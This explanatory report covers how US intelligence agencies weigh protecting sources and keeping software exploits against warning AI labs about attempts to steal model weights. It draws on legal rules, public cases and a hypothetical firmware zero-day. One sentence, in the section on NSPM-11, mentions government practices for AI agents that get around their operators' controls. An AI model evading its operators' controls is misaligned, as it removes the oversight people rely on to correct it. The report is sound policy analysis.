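# Protecting intelligence sources and keeping exploits versus warning AI labs: what a government security baseline can reveal or require

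## What do spy agencies know that an AI lab needs, and why is it kept secret?

Intelligence agencies collect secret information about foreign governments, armed groups and criminals, and some of it bears on the safety of private companies. An agency may learn that a foreign spy service plans to steal from a company, or it may find a weakness in software that thousands of companies run. The companies may be robbed if the agency doesn't warn them, but by warning them it can lose the source of its information or the use of the weakness. Governments have long faced this choice with arms makers, banks and telephone networks, and they now face it with AI labs, the companies that develop frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time).

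A lab's most valuable possession is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but the finished weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model with enough suitable chips. Labs also hold source code, research results and business plans that rivals would want. To get labs to protect all this better, officials can write a security baseline, a minimum set of protections that a government asks or orders labs to have. The secrecy that makes it hard for officials to warn a lab also limits how openly they can explain a baseline.

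In the United States, four agencies matter most. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks, and helps defend the government's own. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates spying inside the country. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs no spies, helps companies and civilian departments protect their networks.

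### Three kinds of secret information

The most urgent thing an agency can know is that a foreign service has targeted a particular lab. The CIA might learn this from a source inside the service, the NSA from an intercepted message, the FBI from watching a suspected spy in California, and any of them from a friendly government. A lab warned of this could search its logs for an intruder, cut the number of people who can reach the weights, or re-examine a contractor. How much it could do depends on how detailed the warning is. A well-run lab already assumes that someone wants its weights, but a report that a service hopes to reach them through a certain supplier, before a certain model launch, would help security staff know where to look. Because very few people could have supplied a report that specific, sharing it could expose the source.

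Agencies also know a good deal about what foreign services can do: which network defenses they get past, how long they can stay inside unseen, how they approach employees, and which suppliers they have already penetrated. The NSA and the CIA hold much of the secret knowledge, which they build up over years from many separate reports. The FBI and CISA add what they learn from investigating break-ins, and private security companies learn from their customers' networks and publish some of what they find. A lab would use this knowledge slowly, to decide what hardware to buy, how far to cut off the computers that hold the weights, and whether to spend its next million dollars on stopping remote intruders or bribed employees. The people who write a security baseline need it for much the same reason, since a baseline has to suit many labs for several years.

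Spy agencies also know of undisclosed flaws in products that labs use. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that someone could use to attack a system, and an exploit is the code or technique for doing so. Vendors eventually learn of most flaws and send their customers a repair, or patch. A zero-day is an exploitable flaw unknown to the vendor and the public; the name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to fix it. Agencies find zero-days through their own researchers, buy them from specialist firms, or notice a foreign service using one. The NSA and the CIA use them to collect intelligence abroad, and the FBI has used them in criminal investigations. A lab that learned of one could change its settings or stop using the product, but it would usually need the vendor to fix the flaw, and the vendor's patch goes to every customer.

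### Why agencies keep it secret

Governments classify information whose release would harm national security, marking it and limiting who may see it. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, set three levels for the United States: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. These cover information whose release officials could expect to cause damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage, respectively. A person may read classified material only with a security clearance, which follows a background check, and a need to know that particular material. The engineer who looks after an AI lab's servers will usually have neither.

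Agencies often keep a report secret to protect sources and methods, the people, systems and techniques through which they obtain intelligence. The content itself may be unsurprising, such as that a foreign service wants a lab's weights, but the service can often trace a leak back to its origin. Suppose that only six officers know their service has chosen a certain lab. The lab receives a warning, drops a contractor and rebuilds part of its network. The service sees its operation fail, asks who knew about it, and has six suspects. If the warning came from an intercepted message instead, the service may change its equipment, and the agency then loses everything else it was collecting from that channel, most of which had nothing to do with AI. In both cases, the lab's defensive measures reveal that it was warned, even if it tells nobody.

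Agencies keep flaws secret for another reason, which is that a flaw is useful only while it remains open. An agency that uses one to read a foreign ministry's mail loses access when the ministry installs the patch. Officials use the term "equity" for an agency's interest in whether information is disclosed or kept secret. Equities can favor either disclosure or secrecy, and the NSA has both kinds because it breaks into networks and also defends them. The US government weighs equities in software flaws through an interagency procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

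### What the public cases show

By late 2026 there was a fair amount of public evidence that people were trying to steal from AI labs, but less about who had sent them. The most detailed case is also the most ambiguous. On September 30, 2026, a team searching OpenAI's San Francisco offices for surveillance equipment found a hidden recorder, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), which reprinted a New York Times report. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI traced the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and one of its engineers, and the FBI arrested him on October 9. Prosecutors allege that he planted the recorder and planned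 to plant others, but they have charged him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Nobody has shown that a government was behind the recordings. In an October filing, prosecutors described frequent contact between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They suggested he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that later filings described more than 160 hours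 of recordings on his laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government's representatives. His lawyers called him an overcurious tinkerer and said prosecutors had produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

The prosecutors have since moved closer to that view. In November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at a hearing on November 24, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, Alex Tse, ordered his release on a $1 million bond that day and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The court has set the trial for January 20, 2027, though the defense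 plans to ask for a delay.

The device itself reveals little about who, if anyone, sponsored it. OpenAI called it sophisticated and said its builder had designed it to evade detection. The FBI's complaint identified a hobbyist's circuit board that sells for $14, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* noted. Both descriptions may be fair, since most of the effort could have gone into the software and the hiding place. OpenAI's own search team could find a recorder, but an intelligence agency has far better means of finding out whether anyone abroad was waiting for the recordings.

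A foreign government has used technology company employees in this way before. In 2022, former Twitter worker Ahmad Abouammo was convicted of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. The Straits Times reports that a second former employee left the country before prosecutors could charge him.

The labs are spending as though they expect the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, relays a Financial Times report of November 24 that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff for risks. The newspaper's sources for the companies' plans are unnamed, but some of the appointments are public. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24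 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on its board. Such people have long experience of how foreign intelligence services work, but they cannot lawfully pass on the classified reports they read in office, and many will no longer see new ones. A lab that hires them still depends on the government to learn of a current operation.

Anthropic gave investors a more specific warning before its stock market listing in November. In its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, it described itself as a continuing target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", Constantin reports, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies list even remote risks in these filings, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages, so a risk's inclusion is weak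 evidence. The line about false identities deserves more weight because it describes something that has already happened, though that sentence did not attribute the applicants to any government. If an agency knew which false names or front companies a foreign service was using, that information could help a recruiter much more than a general instruction to check identities.

Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage of training, on a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In the filing, it told investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company that accepts such delays has good reason to want to know which protections would stop a foreign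 intelligence service, and spy agencies are better placed to judge that.

A model's capabilities can be copied without a break-in or an insider. In September 2026 Anthropic reported "an industrial-scale, covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities" and reproduce them in another model, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. The technique, called distillation, involves asking a model many questions and training a second model on the answers. A lab can see the questions in its own records, so secret intelligence would add less here than in a theft of weights, though it might still identify who was behind the accounts.

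Officials have said publicly that the threat is serious. FBI Director Kash Patel called the protection of American AI work "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities" in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. Timothy Frudd reported in the Epoch Times that Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that companies "need to be wary" of both commercial and state espionage. Clayton named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical capability. A lab's security staff can do almost nothing with warnings this general, and agencies classify the details that would make them useful.

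### A hypothetical case: the firmware flaw

None of these cases lets an outsider watch an agency choose between giving a warning and keeping a secret, so a hypothetical case makes the choice easier to follow.

A US agency has a human source inside a foreign intelligence service. The source reports that the service has been getting into data centers through a flaw in server-management firmware. Firmware is software built into hardware. Server-management firmware commonly runs on a small separate computer inside each server, and technicians use it to monitor, restart or reinstall machines remotely, even when the main part of the machine is off. A building with thousands of servers would be very hard to run without it. AI labs use this firmware on the machines that train their models and store their weights. The vendor does not know about the flaw, so no patch exists. The agency knows the flaw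 well because it uses it to get into networks abroad.

The source has told the agency what a foreign service can do. If the source later names a lab, the agency will also have a targeting report. The flaw is a zero-day, and two governments now have exploits for it. If the labs knew about the flaw, they could separate the management system from the rest of their networks until a patch is available. This is a mitigation, which reduces the harm a flaw can do without repairing it. The labs could also search for signs that someone had already broken in. Without a warning, they have no particular reason to prioritize this work.

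The agency has two reasons to hesitate. One is that the warning may expose its source. Perhaps only a small team in the foreign intelligence service knows how the service gets into data centers. If several American labs suddenly rearrange the same obscure system, that team will come under suspicion. This risk would exist even if the agency had never used the flaw and didn't want to.

The other is that the repair ends the agency's access. Once the vendor issues a patch, the agency's foreign targets can install it as well as the labs, and the agency loses intelligence as they do. It would lose this access even if its own researchers had found the flaw and no human source was involved.

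A step that eases one conflict can leave the other unresolved. If the agency reports the flaw to the vendor without saying how the foreign service uses it, the source is partly protected, but the agency still loses its own access once the flaw is patched. If it instead quietly advises a few labs to close off their management systems and doesn't tell the vendor, it keeps its access abroad. But if the foreign service is already inside one of those labs, it will notice that it has lost its way in and may start looking for the source.

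## What can the government tell a lab about a threat, and when must it?

Before an agency warns a lab about the firmware flaw, it must guess how the foreign service will interpret the lab's reaction. Labs often change their defenses for ordinary reasons, so a change alone is weak evidence of a warning. It is stronger evidence when hardly any lab would have made that change without one.

### How a lab's reaction exposes a source

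Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the foreign service begins by thinking there is a 5% chance that its firmware operation has leaked. It then sees the lab block one obscure function of the management firmware, which happens to be the function the service uses. If there had been a leak, the service would expect to see that block with probability 0.6, since the Americans might have stayed silent or the lab might have been slow. If there had been no leak, the chance of seeing it would be only 0.03. The service's suspicion should now be:

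(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.03 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 51%

Now suppose the lab instead rebuilds its whole management network as part of a general upgrade. The service would again expect this with probability 0.6 if there had been a leak, but with probability 0.4 even without one, because labs often do such work. The same formula gives 0.03 ÷ 0.41, or about 7%, which is only slightly higher than the service's starting estimate.

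The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A starting suspicion of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. The narrow block multiplies those odds by 20, and the broad upgrade multiplies them by 1.5. The table also covers a narrow block that follows a public advisory recommending it to everyone, and a lab that leaves the function open.

| What the service sees | Probability if there was a leak | Probability if there was none | Suspicion afterwards |
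|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow block | 0.6 | 0.03 | 51% |
| Narrow block after a public advisory | 0.6 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Broad upgrade | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Function left open | 0.4 | 0.97 | 2% |

If only six officers knew of the operation, and the service suspects them equally, the narrow block raises the suspicion of each from under 1% to about 9%, which is easily enough to justify searching six homes. If two labs make the same narrow block and the service can find no common cause, it multiplies the odds of a leak by 20 twice, which raises the probability to about 95%. Two broad upgrades raise it only to about 11%. An agency that sends precise instructions to every lab at once therefore takes a much larger risk with its source than one that warns a single lab.

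No real service knows these probabilities, and a nervous one may start hunting for a traitor at 7%. The agency also has to estimate them from the outside, and a mistake could get an officer killed. But the calculation does show that an agency can help protect its source by making the lab's reaction look ordinary. British commanders did this in the Second World War. When decoded messages gave them the position of an enemy convoy, they often sent a reconnaissance plane where the enemy would see it and blame it for the attack that followed.

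Officials also recommend broad measures for reasons they state publicly, which makes similar changes at a lab less conspicuous. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged agencies that run national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption, and to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*. The NSA publicly cited discoveries by frontier AI companies as its reason, and nothing suggests that it was hiding a more specific warning. After an advisory like this, a foreign service learns very little from seeing an organization replace its encryption.

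Broad measures take longer, though, and they can miss the flaw. A lab that updates all its firmware still has the zero-day. Broad measures protect the lab only if they include the right step, such as cutting the management network off from everything else. Someone in the government has to make sure that step is on the list without drawing attention to it.

### The rules that restrict sharing

Even when an agency judges the risk acceptable, its officers need permission to share. Section 3024 of Title 50 of the US Code makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court read an earlier version of this duty very broadly and let the CIA withhold the names of researchers it had funded, whether or not they had needed a promise of secrecy. But Section 3024 forbids only unauthorized disclosure,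 so an agency may still approve a warning. Since 2004, the section has also required the Director to issue guidelines for writing reports without source information, so that they can be shared at the lowest possible classification, or unclassified where practicable.

Executive Order 13526 controls who may read the result. Besides the clearance and the need to know described earlier, a reader must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to someone without a clearance when necessary "to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland". A theft of model weights does not directly threaten anyone's life. An agency head could perhaps treat it as a matter of defending the homeland, but the order leaves that decision to the agency.

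The agency that produced a report can also control where it goes by marking it ORCON ("originator controlled"), which means that any agency that receives it must ask the originator before passing it on. *ICD 710*, a directive on such markings from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), tells originators to use the least restrictive controls that apply, but originators still make that judgment themselves. In the firmware case, an FBI agent in San Francisco may know the lab's head of security well and have the report on her screen, but if the CIA recruited the source and marked the report ORCON, she cannot call the lab about it until the CIA agrees.

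A foreign government may control the information instead. Allies usually share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without their consent, and Executive Order 13526 presumes that unauthorized disclosure of what they supply damages national security. If the source inside the foreign service were working for an ally, that ally could refuse to let Washington warn the lab. American officials could warn the lab anyway, but the ally might then stop sharing intelligence, and the United States would lose far more than one report. An ally has less reason than Washington to care about a theft from an American company, especially if the warning would endanger the ally's own officer.

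### What survives in a tear line

The usual way around these restrictions is sanitization, which means rewriting intelligence so that it no longer shows how it was obtained. The agency can put the rewritten version in a tear line, a part of a classified report written for release at a lower classification. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which took effect in September 2012. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list still included it in April 2026.

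Suppose the source in the firmware case now names a lab. The agency's full report might read: "An officer in the service's technical unit says that since February the unit has entered data centers through the login function of one vendor's server-management firmware. At a meeting on May 12, his chief named the lab as the next target and set its autumn model launch as the deadline." The table shows what happens as the agency removes details from this report.

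| The agency removes | What the lab reads | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|
| The officer, his unit and the meeting | Since February, a foreign service has entered data centers through the login function of a named vendor's management firmware. It plans to enter yours before your autumn launch. | A way to judge how much the source could know |
| The dates | The same service has used this function elsewhere and plans to use it against you. | A period to search in its logs, and a deadline for its defensive work |
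| The foreign service's identity | A capable attacker has used this function elsewhere and plans to use it against you. | What security companies have published about how that service behaves once inside |
| The vendor and the function | A capable attacker enters data centers through server-management firmware and plans to enter yours. | The one setting it needed to change |
| The firmware | A capable attacker is interested in your data centers. | Everything it did not already assume |

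The version without the vendor's name is probably the best compromise in this case. The lab doesn't know which function to block, so it has to isolate all of its management systems, which costs more but protects it against this flaw and others like it. The lab's response is also harder to trace to the source, because it looks more like the broad upgrade in the calculation. If the government removes one more detail, the warning becomes about as useful as the public statements by FBI and intelligence chiefs, and a security team will file it without acting on it.

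An ODNI directive requires the facts and judgments in a tear line to be consistent with the original report, so an analyst may leave out the source but may not falsely credit the discovery to a security company. When an agency passes on raw threat information that names a specific American target or a method of attack, the directive also requires it to attach an unclassified tear line, label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined", and add any context about the source that it can safely give.

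On paper, the report that names the lab should come with an unclassified version. But ODNI lets agencies leave several kinds of information out of a tear line, and two of them cover much of what a lab would want to know. One is "counterintelligence information", which in US intelligence rules means information about foreign spying. A report that a spy service plans to rob a lab fits that description almost exactly. The other is "sensitive compartmented information", especially restricted material that includes much of what the NSA intercepts. Agencies may still include either kind, but the directive gives a cautious officer ample grounds to refuse. The rule that ORCON threat reports must carry tear lines also doesn't apply to "sensitive series reporting", where an agency would probably put reports from its best-placed sources.

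An intelligence agency can ask another agency for a tear line. The originating agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or U.S. critical infrastructure. It must explain a refusal. The requesting agency can appeal to the originating agency's head, and its own head can eventually take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. This system is reasonable for disputes between agencies, but a lab has no part in it and, because it never sees the report, doesn't know there is anything to request.

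### Does anyone have a duty to warn?

US intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn, but it covers only violence. Then-Director of National Intelligence James Clapper set it out in July 2015 in Directive 191, ODNI's *Duty to Warn*. An agency that acquires "credible and specific information" about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The victim need not be American, and the target can be a place of business. The duty would apply if a foreign service planned to kidnap a lab's chief scientist or bomb its data center while people were inside, but not if it planned to copy the lab's weights.

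emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015), a blog post about the directive, argues that the boundary is less clear and claims that the NSA has secretly read "serious bodily harm" to include threats to property. Even if the NSA has done so elsewhere, Directive 191 defines serious bodily injury separately, requiring a substantial risk of death or a serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. A lab might also argue that stolen weights could help someone build a weapon and kill people later, but that harm would be too remote to count as impending, and the agency couldn't name a victim to warn.

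Even where the duty applies, an agency may waive it if a warning would "unduly endanger" US personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. It may also waive the duty if the victim already knows of the threat or if there is no reasonable way to reach them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) noted that the obligation was not binding in all circumstances. Since agencies may withhold a warning about a planned murder to protect a source, a lab can hardly expect a stronger duty to warn it about threats to its files.

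Still, Directive 191 makes it harder for agencies to keep silent out of habit. When officers are unsure whether a threat meets the threshold and no ground for a waiver exists, they must decide in favor of warning. One senior officer confirms that the information is specific enough to be useful, and a different one should decide on any waiver. The agency must record its reasons for not warning, and it can warn anonymously if that is the only way to protect the source. The directive requires none of this when an agency learns of a planned theft from a lab. Nobody outside government could enforce it anyway, because ODNI wrote it to create no legal rights.

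The closest equivalent for hacking is in Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in February 2013. He directed the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that unclassified reports on cyber threats that identify a specific target are produced promptly, and he called for a process to get those reports to the target quickly. In the firmware case, this would favor a warning once the source named the lab. While the source had described only the method, there would be no specific target to notify. The order required officials to consider the need to protect sources, and it provided classified reports only for critical infrastructure companies authorized to receive them. It commits the government to warn targets, but a lab can't sue if an agency fails to do so.

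Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Obama issued in July 2016, assigns federal agencies their roles after a cyberattack. The FBI takes the lead on investigating the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim repair its systems, and ODNI coordinates intelligence support. The first agency to learn of an incident must quickly notify the other relevant agencies. The directive gives a lab several agencies to turn to after a break-in, but it doesn't require any agency to reveal a secret report beforehand.

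The FBI delivers many of the warnings. When its agents find evidence that hackers have broken into a company, they try to notify it. A federal victims' rights law also requires investigators to identify the victims of a crime and tell them about available services as soon as they can without interfering with the investigation. A lab whose weights had been stolen could qualify as a victim under that law, which covers institutions that have lost money through a crime, but a lab that a foreign service only planned to rob would generally have suffered no such loss. The VEP charter exempts warnings to victims from its review, so an agency need not decide whether to report the flaw to the vendor before warning a victim.

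Even an early warning from the FBI can fail. In September 2015, an agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers had got into at least one of its computers. His call went to the help desk, and the contractor who took it wasn't sure he was a real FBI agent. The committee did not hire a security company to remove the intruders until the following spring. Large AI labs now have security chiefs whom the FBI can reach directly, which makes this mistake less likely, but they could still ignore a vague warning.

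### The 2015 information-sharing law

Congress has passed a law about sharing threat information, but it too stops short of requiring a warning. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows the government to distribute threat information and companies to share it with the government and one another, as Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains. The information consists mainly of "cyber threat indicators", such as an address that attackers use or the signature of a malicious file, and of defensive measures. (People often call the law CISA 2015, although it is separate from the agency with the same initials.)

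Most of the Act's protections are for companies that give information. They include limits on liability and an exemption from public records requests, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The Act does less to encourage sharing by the government. It required intelligence, defense, justice and homeland security officials to write procedures for the timely sharing of what the government knows, including classified indicators for people with clearances, but only in ways consistent with protecting sources and methods. It also expressly disclaims any duty to share an indicator, or to warn or act after receiving one.

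Even this modest law, which was due to expire on September 30, 2025, lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11, 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The House has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep that provision, but the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has resisted a simple renewal over free speech concerns.

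If the Act lapses, the FBI can still call a lab. The greater risk is that the lab's lawyers will hesitate to let it send anything back. That matters because the lab's logs may be the only way to confirm that a source was right or to identify other companies the same intruder has reached. Federal News Network reports that industry groups also consider the Act essential to Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities. In July, the government set up a related group for AI developers and essential services providers to share flaws that AI systems discover, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The labs mainly supply information to that group, which was not designed to tell them who is trying to steal from them.

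### NSPM-11 and the "willing" labs

The most direct instruction to share intelligence with AI labs came from President Donald Trump on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster, but section 4(c) orders the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. They had 120 days, until October 3, to do this, working through the NSA's AI Security Center.

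The partnerships "may include sharing threat intelligence". They may also include joint exercises in which friendly teams attack a lab's systems, help vetting staff, joint security research, better protection for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. A lab worried about foreign spies would ask for much the same help. For example, agencies could check job applicants against the false identities they know foreign services use, without giving the lab a list of them.

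But only the partnerships are mandatory. The four officials could carry out the order through joint exercises and research alone, without ever sharing a secret report. A lab that declines to join gets nothing from the section, even if a foreign intelligence service badly wants its weights. Trump did not change the rules on originator control or tear lines in the public text, so warnings to a partner lab would still have to follow them. He promised a classified annex within 90 days "to address sensitive national security issues", and it could contain more specific instructions. Section 4(c) also does not include the FBI or CISA among the officials and agencies in charge, although the FBI usually delivers warnings inside the United States.

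It is unclear whether the officials met the October deadline. Partnerships with intelligence agencies can exist without an announcement, so the lack of one proves little. The NSA was working with some labs by then. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, described the agency's key role in a voluntary program for testing models, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. A lab could take part in such testing for years without receiving intelligence about its enemies.

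Two announcements in October touched on this question but didn't settle it. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that on October 4, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure organizations, and that CISA had no visible role in the project. Later, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* credits part of the work to the NSA's "Super Intelligence Security Center", apparently the AI Security Center under a new name. The practices, which concern AI agents that get around their operators' controls, include notifying the government of incidents but contain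 no commitment that the government will notify developers of threats.

Section 3(b) of the memorandum could make sharing harder. In it, Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's analysis, interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "threat intelligence sharing", but they must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

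That list includes threat intelligence, which suggests that the drafters expected some sharing to depend on contracts and wanted a way to preserve it. An agency doesn't need a waiver to warn a lab it has fallen out with, because Section 3(b) is about contracts, and an FBI agent needs no contract to visit a lab's head of security. But the lab could lose the standing arrangement, with its regular meetings and secure equipment, that would make a detailed warning easiest to deliver. It could also come to doubt that the departments cancelling its contracts would treat it as a "willing" partner. A foreign intelligence service might see a lab in that position as an easier target.

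### How well has threat sharing worked?

Government auditors have found for years that companies don't get enough useful information about threats. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed companies in critical industries for a 2010 report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. It found that 98% expected timely and actionable threat information from the government to a great or moderate extent, but only 27% said they were getting it. The survey came before nearly all of the rules described here, but in 2023 GAO still found obstacles to sharing, including the difficulty of getting classified information to companies.

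Under the 2015 Act, CISA runs a system that automatically sends indicators to anyone who signs up. In a 2020 report, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that more organizations had joined but the quality of the information had improved little, partly because many indicators lacked enough context to act on. A 2024 follow-up found that the number of indicators shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped supplying them. A lab that relied on this feed would have lost most of it because of a decision by an organization it probably couldn't identify.

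These figures describe bulk feeds, which carry thousands of technical details to many recipients. For an agency that learns of a plot against one lab, a 2019 audit of the FBI's victim notifications by the Justice Department's inspector general is more relevant. He found that the FBI's notification records were incomplete and unreliable, and that agents had not informed all victims of their rights. Because of the poor records, the FBI could not easily show how quickly it had warned companies or whether it had missed some.

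None of these audits covered AI labs, and none could count the warnings that agencies withheld to protect a source. An inspector general with the right clearances could count them if agencies kept records of them. Directive 191 requires such records for threats to life but not for thefts from companies, so the government may not know how often it has let such a theft go ahead.

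## How does the government decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it?

Agencies must usually leave a record when they keep quiet about a software flaw, unlike when they keep quiet about a planned theft. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) also sets deadlines and has a board on which agencies vote. The board mainly chooses whether to "disseminate" a flaw, by telling the vendor so that the vendor can fix it, or "restrict" it, by keeping the knowledge inside the government, and perhaps among its partners, so that agencies can use the flaw.

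### From a secret policy to a public charter

In a classified directive of January 2008, President George W. Bush ordered the work that led to the VEP, and the first version took effect on February 16, 2010. The NSA's own hackers helped create the need for it. In *After the Flood*, an article he wrote with the Columbia University scholar Jason Healey, Daniel (2026) recalls that the hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to report them to the vendors.

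The process hardly functioned for its first three years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, described the problem in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day. He said the NSA reviewed the flaws it found, but its reviews did not reach the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy, where nobody was making the other agencies take part.

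The public learned of the VEP in April 2014 because of a flaw called Heartbleed. The flaw was in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory that might contain passwords or encryption keys. Bloomberg News, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. ODNI denied this, saying that intelligence agencies had learned of the flaw when everyone else did and would have reported anything so serious. To support the denial, ODNI revealed that a review process existed and was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities".

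No public evidence confirms Bloomberg's report, and the dates make it somewhat hard to believe. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty version in March 2012, so the NSA would have had to find the flaw within weeks. But ODNI did not mention that, until the year before, agencies had largely ignored the process it was citing.

In 2016, the government released a redacted copy of the 2010 charter because of a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. That summer a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools, and in 2017 criminals used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread ransomware around the world. Senators from both parties then proposed writing the VEP into law, but their bill did not pass. The White House instead published a new charter on November 15, 2017. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a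 former head of the NSA's hacking unit, hoped it would make legislation unnecessary, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy*.

The new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity. It favors disclosing a flaw unless an agency has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. The 2010 version put more weight on the government's own interests.

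The 2017 charter still appears to be in force. No public document has replaced it, and an official copy of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* from April 2026 still defines the VEP as the review under that charter "or any successor document". Daniel and Healey also treated the VEP as the current process when they called for changes to it in September 2026. Parts of the charter are out of date, though. It puts the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge, but the White House abolished that post in 2018, so an "equivalent successor" must now do the job. It also cites rules for appeals from a 2017 memorandum that later presidents have replaced.

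A president could also change the process without telling the public. Andi Wilson of the think tank New America told FCW in 2017 that the charter is "policy not law" and that any administration could alter it "with the stroke of a pen". Congress has since required intelligence agencies to tell its intelligence committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit. That requirement does not clearly cover a change in how the board judges the flaws it receives.

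### Who sits on the board

The Equities Review Board (ERB) meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. Its ten members are the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA, and the Departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Justice's seat includes the FBI. Homeland Security's includes the Secret Service and a cyber defense center that is now part of CISA. Defense's includes both the intelligence and defensive sides of the NSA, as well as Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking.

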